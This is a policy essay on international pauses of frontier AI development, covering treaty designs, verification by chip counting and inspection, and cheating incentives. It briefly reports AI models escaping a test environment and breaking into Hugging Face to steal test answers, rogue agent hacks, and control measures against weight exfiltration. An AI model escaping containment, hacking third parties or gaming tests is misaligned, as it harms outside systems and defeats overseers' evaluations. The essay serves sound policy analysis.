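Most proposals begin with a ban on large training runs because those are the easiest to find. But better methods would still improve AI under such a ban, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

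AI-run research is harder to stop, because the agents that write code and run experiments are already trained, so a ban on training would not affect them. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would be too broad. By June 2026, Claude was already writing the large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A more practical rule might cap the computing power that a developer gives to agents working without close human direction.

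The technology policy group IFP interprets "pacing" automated research more loosely. Developers would prioritize work that made further automation safer, but AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. People who say they want to pace AI may therefore disagree about whether progress should slow down at all.

A ban on releasing new models would be simple to check, but it would not cover what companies do with models they don't release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

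Governments could also halt the production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues consider going further and dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the chips and factories it needed. But the public would lose the AI services it already uses, so under their draft agreement governments would keep the existing chips and monitor them.

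### When a pause should start and end

A pause could start on a fixed date, after an accident, or when a model reached a certain level of ability. OpenAI already has a trigger of the last kind, having pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level in its safety policy, until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in may have crossed that threshold. OpenAI restricted access to the prototype but did not confirm whether the model had reached the critical level. Letting a company judge for itself whether it must pause is a serious weakness in any trigger.

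Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for a trigger, because by the time it came, limits on training might no longer be enough and more chips would have spread.

Starting early also has risks. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of that plan, argues that a pause that starts too early or is badly run can leave the world worse off. Political support may run out before the most dangerous period, and other developers may catch up. Researchers may also spend the pause studying models too unlike the later ones. Safety research done before the transformer, for example, might have been mostly useless afterwards. These risks are a strong argument for waiting if governments can recognise the last safe moment to stop, but Scher and colleagues doubt that they can.

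How long a pause should last depends on what people want to do with the time. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and they suggest lifting the restrictions once it has years of proven success and experts agree that its methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to resume development. These conditions are sensible but not quantified, so the parties could argue for years over whether they had met them.

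### The draft US–China agreement

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council. Others could join later, but keeping the council small would let it change the rules quickly as technology improved. The two countries would try to bring in every other state by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and threatening sanctions. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

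The draft's most controversial part is its restriction of research. The restriction covers work that would make general-purpose models more capable or help people evade inspection, and it could expand to approaches other than today's neural networks. Scher and colleagues worry that one of these other approaches might need far fewer chips, which would make the limits on training useless. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and hope to spare most work outside AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

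Critics worry that an agreement to pause development would help authoritarian governments, because officials would have to track researchers and oversee computing centres. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This answer depends heavily on superintelligence being close. Someone who thinks it is many decades away would see the surveillance as a definite harm and the benefit as remote.

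They also admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, hurt financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and cede the American lead. Losing the lead may be the hardest of these for Washington to accept, though it would also make the deal attractive to Beijing.

A shorter pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. A system capable enough to solve alignment might be too dangerous to build before anyone had solved it, and people would have to trust or control the system while it worked. The AI Futures Project is more willing to take that risk.

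### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced a detailed scenario in July 2026, called Plan A because it is a recommendation. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development is paused for only part of that time, and for much of it AI keeps improving under a shared limit.

In the scenario, a series of AI shocks in the late 2020s convinces the United States to propose a joint regime to China. The two governments take control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

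In the early 2030s companies keep training and selling models from these data centres. Both countries set the same ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at models about as capable as the greatest human experts and put huge numbers of copies to work on alignment. Slow data links prevent the models from sending out their weights, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. If researchers become very certain that the systems are safe, governments begin around 2040 to hand them ultimate control over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence comes after that.

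Computing power still grows during the slowdown. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the American limit for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, 250 times the number sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The extra compute lets developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. They could, for example, keep models that reason in readable text and ban more efficient ones that reason in numbers people can't follow. Governments would slow the improvement of algorithms instead, because algorithms can leak to a secret project more easily than guarded chips can.

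Plan A also favours "total research transparency". *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains that almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs would be visible, but model weights would stay secret. Outside experts could then check safety claims, and companies would have less reason to race because competitors could copy their advances.

The plan's co-author roughly estimates that secret projects could use 38% of the progress made under this policy, compared with 7% under the tightest secrecy. In return, the wider world would get 90% of the information relevant to safety, instead of none. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted penalties for sharing advanced methods, since somebody might discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to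 judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could secretly use it.

The limits on growth would be hard to negotiate. *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that a limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already had. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* objects more fundamentally that millions of AI systems at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence long before 2040. One reply is that research on legal chips would be visible and highly regulated, but that helps only if people can understand the research quickly enough to identify the dangerous parts.

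The co-author gives a 95% chance of a great future under a well-executed Plan A, 50% under a ten-year slowdown enforced only by crude compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses by someone who helped write the plan. The comparison also favors Plan A, because it sets a well-run version of that policy against a crude slowdown. Even so, the co-author rates the crude slowdown far above no slowdown.

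### Longer pauses and restricted chip supply

Plan A also describes Plan S, which would shut down frontier development. Some supporters want the shutdown to last more than 25 years. One of its authors wrote that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the scenario, suggested another variant, Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, which would happen more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The contributor thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The plan would avoid most restrictions on speech but leave developers little spare compute for safer, less efficient methods.

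Alexander gives several reasons not to pause for much longer than Plan A proposes. Agreements tend to break down, people with hidden chips have more time to build something dangerous, and better technology makes cheating easier. The world would also go longer without AI's help against dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Supporters of a longer pause can answer that none of this matters if people build superintelligence before they can control it. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which nobody can reliably measure.

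Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a much milder design. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could go on training frontier models, so this is not a pause. Supplier countries could make it a pause by requiring a ban on larger training runs for certification, but they would have to obey the ban themselves. The scheme would have less influence over China as Chinese chip factories improved.

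| Design | Who is bound | What stops | What continues | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China, then as many states as possible | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, narrow systems and approved smaller runs | Decades if necessary |
| Plan A | The US and China, then other states | Models above a shared ceiling | Regulated development, with fast growth in compute | Superintelligence delayed until about 2040 |
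| Plan A* | Same as Plan A | Most growth in chip supply | Research, at a slower pace | 15–30 years |
| Plan S | All frontier developers | Frontier development | No frontier development | More than 25 years |
| Belfield | States that import advanced chips | Chip sales to states without certified regulation | Regulated frontier training | Open-ended |

### Stopping alone

A company or country could pause without waiting for an agreement, but it could lose its lead and achieve very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If a single American company paused, competitors would catch up sooner, because its closest competitors are other American companies with similar numbers of chips.

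Slowing down would use up the lead more gradually than stopping. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and reduces its speed by a fraction *s*, while its rival carries on as before. The rival catches up after *L* ÷ *s* months. With a six-month lead, the rival catches up in six months if the leader stops, a year if it continues at half speed and two years if it continues at three-quarters speed.

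If the American frontier stopped moving, Chinese developers would have less to copy as they approached it, so they might take longer than six months to catch up, but they probably still would eventually.

A pause can also make the danger worse if the leading company stops and a less careful rival overtakes it. Every company has a reason to believe it is more careful than its rivals, so all of them may keep racing even if they would all prefer to stop.

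The same small lead is also a problem for people who want to race. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says a plan to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. If six months is too short to make a pause worthwhile, it is also very little time to make superintelligence safe.

A developer's lead is most valuable if the developer saves it for the most dangerous point and uses the time for safety work. For most of the time before then, offering to pause if rivals do looks better than stopping alone. A company could publish exactly what it would stop, which rivals would have to stop too, and what proof it would accept. It would lose almost nothing if the others refused, and they would find it harder to claim that nobody else was willing.

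Smaller unilateral steps are already happening. Anthropic paused some of its training after hacks by rogue AI agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2 September 2026). A company can stop a particular training run for safety reasons and still compete to develop advanced AI.

### What companies, governments and critics have said

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months the training of AI systems" more powerful than GPT-4. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. No leading company agreed to pause.

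In a statement in late 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. With no fixed end date, the ban could last indefinitely, but it would not necessarily stop the training of all models more capable than today's.

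On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). It was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the top companies to find a coordinated way to pause and promised to help build the systems needed for a credible pause. OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before.

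By late July some senior people at OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

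The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. The following day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

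AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed, either in one country or internationally. By that definition, a government could pace AI without ever stopping its development, so many people who would disagree about any particular pause can still support pacing.

In September Pachocki wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute for imposed restraint, and that summer Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) had reported that companies were backing away from existing ones.

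Some American politicians want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress.

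On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger. Even if the non-profits win, a California court could not bind developers in China.

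The Chinese government's 2023 initiative calls for AI to remain under human control, but it also defends every country's right to develop the technology and doesn't propose a pause. Chinese researchers have been sceptical of American companies' motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University, notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it raised the idea of a pause. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere, but a pause would suit a company already near the front, and Chinese negotiators would surely notice that.

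Many opponents of a pause reject the reason for it as well as the method. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But people can support a pause without believing that extinction is inevitable, and Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of it would justify one. The harder disagreement is over how large the risk is and how much a pause would reduce it.

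A long pause could also delay medical treatments and economic growth for everyone. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant work towards restraint, but accepts that these delays could outweigh the benefits of the pauses actually available, even if AI still posed a significant risk.

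## Checking that a pause is being kept

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a pause unless it can tell whether the other has stopped. Most proposals for checking this concentrate on AI chips, which inspectors can count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into two checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it says it does, and that it has no large undeclared cluster. A country that wants to cheat only has to get past one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weaker one.

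Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This scale spares universities and small companies, but the methods may not work for limits as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose. They would monitor clusters of more than sixteen H100s.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most of the technology for these checks needs years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without it. The table lists the steps in the order inspectors would take them.

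| Step | What it can show | What it can't show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and count chips | That the declared chips exist | Whether the list is complete | Usable now, with access to sites |
| Compare the count with factory output | How many chips are missing | Where they are | Good for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Seal and film the sites | That nobody has moved the chips | What the chips are computing | Usable now, with access to sites |
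| Distinguish training from inference | Which sites could be training a model | What they are training | Slow links need minor changes to equipment; other methods need research |
| Recheck samples of work | That declared work took place | Work that nobody declared | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Search for hidden sites | Most large sites, and some small ones | That no hidden site exists | Usable now, but weak below 10 megawatts |

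### Counting and watching declared chips

Each government would begin by declaring its data centres and the number and owners of the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras. Military sites are the hardest to inspect, because governments may refuse to let a rival in. If the agreement exempted them, a government could carry out a forbidden training run in one. Barnett warns that governments expecting a pause might stockpile chips.

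To check whether the declarations are complete, inspectors would add up the chips every factory has made, subtract those owners have scrapped, and compare the result with the count. This should work well for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory to the data centre if they had the same access to Chinese factories as to TSMC's. Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the others belonged to small or unknown owners. Governments could trace more chips by requiring chipmakers and resellers to hand over their sales records, although smugglers are unlikely to keep accurate records.

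Inspectors then need to make sure nobody moves the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses tamper-evident cameras at nuclear plants and checks the buildings' designs for hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres. Inspectors could also revisit random samples of chips and use signal timing to check the chips' locations between visits.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

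If a pause lets people keep using existing models, inspectors have to distinguish inference from training. Power readings can help, but a government could try to disguise them. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in slowing the links between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but have only a very slow link to the outside. That link is fast enough to carry text for customers but too slow for the corrections that chips exchange in training.

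Suppose the outside link is limited to 10 megabits per second. At four bytes per token, it could carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second. But the 100 gigabytes of corrections in the earlier DiLoCo example would take 22 hours to send. Even if the groups combined their results only after every 83 minutes of computing, as in that example, they would be idle about 94% of the time.

Slow links between groups of chips can't enforce a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, because 128 H100s could reach it by themselves in about six months. Reinforcement learning is another problem, because much of its computing can be inference, in which a model generates practice attempts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, is unlikely to be enough.

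A stricter method is to account for everything the chips do. The owner records every job, and inspectors use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing took place. If the recorded jobs add up to much less than the estimate, the owner has left something out.

The lower the limit on training compute, the more precisely inspectors must account for how chips are used. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s running at 50% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors accounted for 95% of that, the remaining 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be more than six times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft. Inspectors would have to account for over 99% to rule out one forbidden run. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, a cheat using the same unexplained 5% would need more than 15 months to exceed it.

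Inspectors also need to know that the records are true. They can rerun random parts of a declared job and see whether the results match. Suppose a developer divides a job into 1,000 parts and lies about 50 of them. Inspectors who rerun 60 parts have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. If the developer lies about only 10, the chance falls below half. A developer might also fake results that pass the test, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to detect this.

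To rerun a training job, inspectors need its code, data and weights, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a small data centre that both countries help to secure. The inspecting country would supply and run the computers, and the inspected country would control what information left the building, perhaps only a pass or a fail. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar shared facility, along with monitoring equipment in ordinary data centres. They judge that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

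Chips could provide some of this evidence through signed reports of what they run. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing security features would stop a determined government, since individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar ones. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Separate devices that record the traffic between chips would be easier to trust, because both sides could take samples apart to look for hidden functions. But thorough monitoring might take millions of these devices, and the strongest versions would need redesigned network equipment.

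### Searching for hidden sites

Inspectors can only monitor a data centre if they know it exists. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit for satellite searches comes from a test of a program that scans images for data centres. The program found every site above that size (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four below it. The main clue is cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery that looks out of place on a small building, while a 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket.

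Satellite images also reveal construction that doesn't match what companies have announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found such mismatches at sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates. The images can't show the chips inside a building, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that even the number and type of chips are hard to work out from them. Images are therefore most useful for choosing which buildings inspectors should visit.

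Electricity records can reveal a site that draws the same large amount of power day and night, but many factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a site with its own generators might not appear in a utility's records. Infrared images can pick up waste heat, though a government could put the chips inside a factory that is already hot. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or visible signs would reveal a data center hidden on the seabed.

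Inspectors can also track purchases of transformers, cooling equipment and other specialised parts. A government that hid a data centre in an unusual place might need a specialist supplier. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience of building data centres underwater, so a government that hired one would have to trust the company's staff to keep the secret.

Large AI projects involve many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Governments could offer informants money, anonymity and asylum for their families. A US programme for reporting financial misconduct pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying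 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start them quickly. Their reliability is unclear, because a government secretly breaking the pause could choose a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. AI agents would also let it use fewer people. Intelligence agencies can search without the other country's consent, but they may not want to reveal how they got their evidence.

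A treaty could also let inspectors visit any suspicious building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request such an inspection in another member country, which can't refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

If a government conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. But if inspectors track every new chip, they only have to find the old ones once.

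### What a 98.5% tracking rate would miss

Plan A's supporters cite an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 300,000 would remain untracked. Barnett estimates that a frontier training run needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the untracked chips would be enough for at least three runs at once. Used together at 50% utilisation, they would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in under two hours.

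The table shows what an untracked remainder could do if one project controlled all of it.

| Share tracked | H100-equivalents missing | Power needed | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 million | 1,000 MW | 2 days |
| 98.5% | 300,000 | 300 MW | 8 days |
| 99.5% | 100,000 | 100 MW | 23 days |
| 99.95% | 10,000 | 10 MW | 230 days |

Even a rate of 98.5% would be hard to reach. If inspectors accounted for every other chip in the world, they would still have to find more than half of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. They would also need a very accurate estimate of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an error that inflated its estimate of the world's AI compute by around 1 million H100-equivalents, over three times the number missing in this example. Governments with access to factory records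 should do better, but they could still miss a large cluster if their total were off by a small percentage.

But one project is unlikely to control all the missing chips, because many would be in small batches with owners who don't know each other. A project that gathered a tenth of them would have 30,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks. It would need 30 megawatts of power, cooling, fast network equipment, and a building or several linked ones. It would also need training data and engineers who could keep the chips running without the manufacturer's help. Each of these could give inspectors a lead, so a hidden project of this size would probably be much harder to run than the chip count alone suggests.

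A covert project could need far less computing power if it started from an existing frontier model. Its staff could keep a secret copy of the weights when the pause began and use a few thousand chips to train the model further or to run AI agents that look for better methods. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the plan's estimates for covert projects are substantially uncertain and that team members had different intuitions about them.

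### Putting inspectors inside AI companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could start checking without any new technology. Under its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change them. AI companies already keep most of these records, so they would mainly need to give inspectors access. The inspectors could use AI agents to search the material.

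Using inspectors would be much faster than waiting for secure monitoring devices, and it would allow more detailed rules. Inspectors could check how long AI agents work on research without human supervision, or which skills a company is training a model to improve, neither of which a power meter can measure.

Whole-Lab Inspection is also far more intrusive, because inspectors would see a company's plans, conversations and methods. With a shared data centre, a rival might learn only whether the company had passed. Choussat and Khoja answer that governments can already steal most of this information by bribing employees or hacking into companies' systems.

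Inspectors could learn more than spies, who may get only part of what they want and risk arrest. An inspector would have legal, organised access to nearly everything. American companies would probably lose more because they are ahead, and any methods the inspectors took home could help a hidden project. Plan A accepts a similar loss of secrecy, since it would make almost all algorithmic research public. But the US government may well find it easier to accept spending a few years developing better devices than to let Chinese officials read OpenAI's messages.

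Inspectors inside companies can't see projects elsewhere, either. Choussat and Khoja would therefore audit chipmakers' production and sales, compare the totals with declared chips, and check satellite images and electricity use. So Whole-Lab Inspection needs the same chip count and search for hidden sites as the other plans. It replaces only the difficult work of deducing from outside what declared chips are doing.

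The two approaches could be used in sequence. Choussat and Khoja expect inspections to provide time to develop better technology, and inspectors could give up some of their access as monitoring devices proved reliable. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures now.

### Why algorithm research is hardest to check

Counting chips does little to stop small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of these methods using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computing in three days, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

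Deciding what inspectors should look for is also hard. Code that lets a permitted model run on less computing power may also reduce the computing power needed to train a forbidden one. A researcher can think of an important idea at home, explain it in a few sentences and test it after the pause ends. Inspectors can more easily check whether chips are in a data centre.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. Companies could register research plans in advance, submit papers before publication and let AI systems review their code. Governments could station auditors in companies full-time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at power plants since 1978. These measures work best on organisations that inspectors already know about.

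The most useful idea may be to check large training runs for methods that didn't exist when the pause began. A secret team could still discover a better method on eight chips, but it couldn't use the method on a large monitored cluster without exposing it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so the team would want a large cluster even to test its method. A team with a large hidden cluster would escape this check, so finding hidden chips matters for limiting research too.

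A legal ban on frontier research would deter many people even if no one were caught breaking it. Scher guesses that it would cut the effort devoted to this research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies, investors and scientists would obey, though he calls the figure speculative. Few people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview many of them, at least until AI agents take over most of the research.

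### Surveillance and concentrated power

Many measures for checking research involve watching people. Scher's list includes lie detectors, undercover operations against researchers willing to break the rules, and software that monitors employees' computers. He warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Searching a laboratory for forbidden AI work would also let a government read unrelated material there.

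Critics called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules apply to factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. He compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers, pharmacies and doctors without turning the country into a police state.

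Phones and laptops would be exempt because they are poor substitutes for AI chips. Alexander says the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which not even the Chinese government could do secretly.

This is a good answer to the charge that Plan A would monitor everyone's devices today, but it gets weaker as ordinary hardware improves. At current growth rates, the computing power of consumer devices will double by the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI speeds up the economy. Plan A suggests that governments might then have to cap and tax consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI. Governments would then be deciding what people's own computers could do, even though nobody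 would need a licence for a laptop.

Better algorithms could make that point arrive sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after three years someone could train a model as good as today's best with only 0.2–0.4% of today's phones and computers. Linking millions of devices would still be extremely difficult. But unless it also slowed research, a government trying to prevent such training would have more reason each year to monitor ordinary hardware. Alexander's reply is therefore less convincing for a pause that lasts decades, or for one that restricts research as tightly as Scher and colleagues propose.

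Another objection is that the plan would concentrate power. The chips in Plan A's data centres would eventually let either the United States or China halt computing there. Other countries would depend on both governments for computing power that their hospitals, companies and armed forces might need. The plan would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander accepts would be a real loss of freedom.

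Alexander argues that an uncontrolled race concentrates power even more, because one company or government may win it. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms and gives other countries a share of compute. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. But Alexander also worries that a government could adopt the ban on open weights without the requirement to publish algorithms.

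Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to large clusters, designing equipment that reveals as little as possible, and requiring several parties to approve any use of verification technology to shut down chips. The United States and China would have to agree to these safeguards, and smaller countries would have little power to stop the two from later agreeing to weaken them.

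## Responding to violations and ending a pause

Suppose American inspectors find a secret Chinese training project during a pause. If the project is a year from overtaking the best American models, the United States has time to restart its own development or try to stop the project, but if it is only a week away, the discovery is almost useless. A government thinking of cheating can work this out in advance, so inspections deter it only if they would probably detect the cheating while the other side could still respond.

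In arms control, a breakout is a return to forbidden work, whether secret or open. The response window is the time the other side has to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. A secret project might need 12 months to overtake its rival. If inspectors take 10 months to detect it and the rival then needs 3 months to restart its own training, the response comes a month too late.

### How the response window shrinks

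In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this window changes during a pause. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves its AI through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast at first and slows as less is left to copy.

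A follower therefore needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*) ÷ *δ* months, where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap when the leader stops and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. For example, if diffusion closes 13.4% of the gap a month and starts out four times as fast as the follower's own research, catching up takes ln(5) ÷ 0.134, or 12 months. In Gan's full model, research speeds up over time and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month. Gan chose that rate so that catching up would still take 12 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project.

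During the pause, both countries stop improving their models, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so the potential speed of research doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more compute and catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.74 months after two.

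Better monitoring can make up for the lost time, but it has drawbacks. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats undetected, it receives 3.2 and the country that keeps pausing receives 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts development and the cheat's payoff drops to 1.0. Cheating therefore risks 1.5 to gain 0.7, and it stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance (0.7 ÷ 2.2) of catching it in time.

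A shorter window takes more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32%. In Gan's units, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 10.3 ÷ *w* when the window is *w* months, or 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years. Each country gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither would accept a reduction of 1.80. The reduction equals the gain when the window is 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. If the reduction is half as large, cooperation can continue until month 31.8. By then so little of the proposed three-year pause is left that it would end before a cheat could catch up.

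### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and changing one assumption at a time alters the result substantially, so these dates are not forecasts.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
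| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| Secret progress by the leader also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and prove it | 25.5 |

The row on equal compute counts against the hope that China will be readier to sign once it has caught up in compute. At the start of the pause, a follower with as many chips as the leader but six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. The two countries could then have an agreement only if monitoring cost at least a third less than in the basic example.

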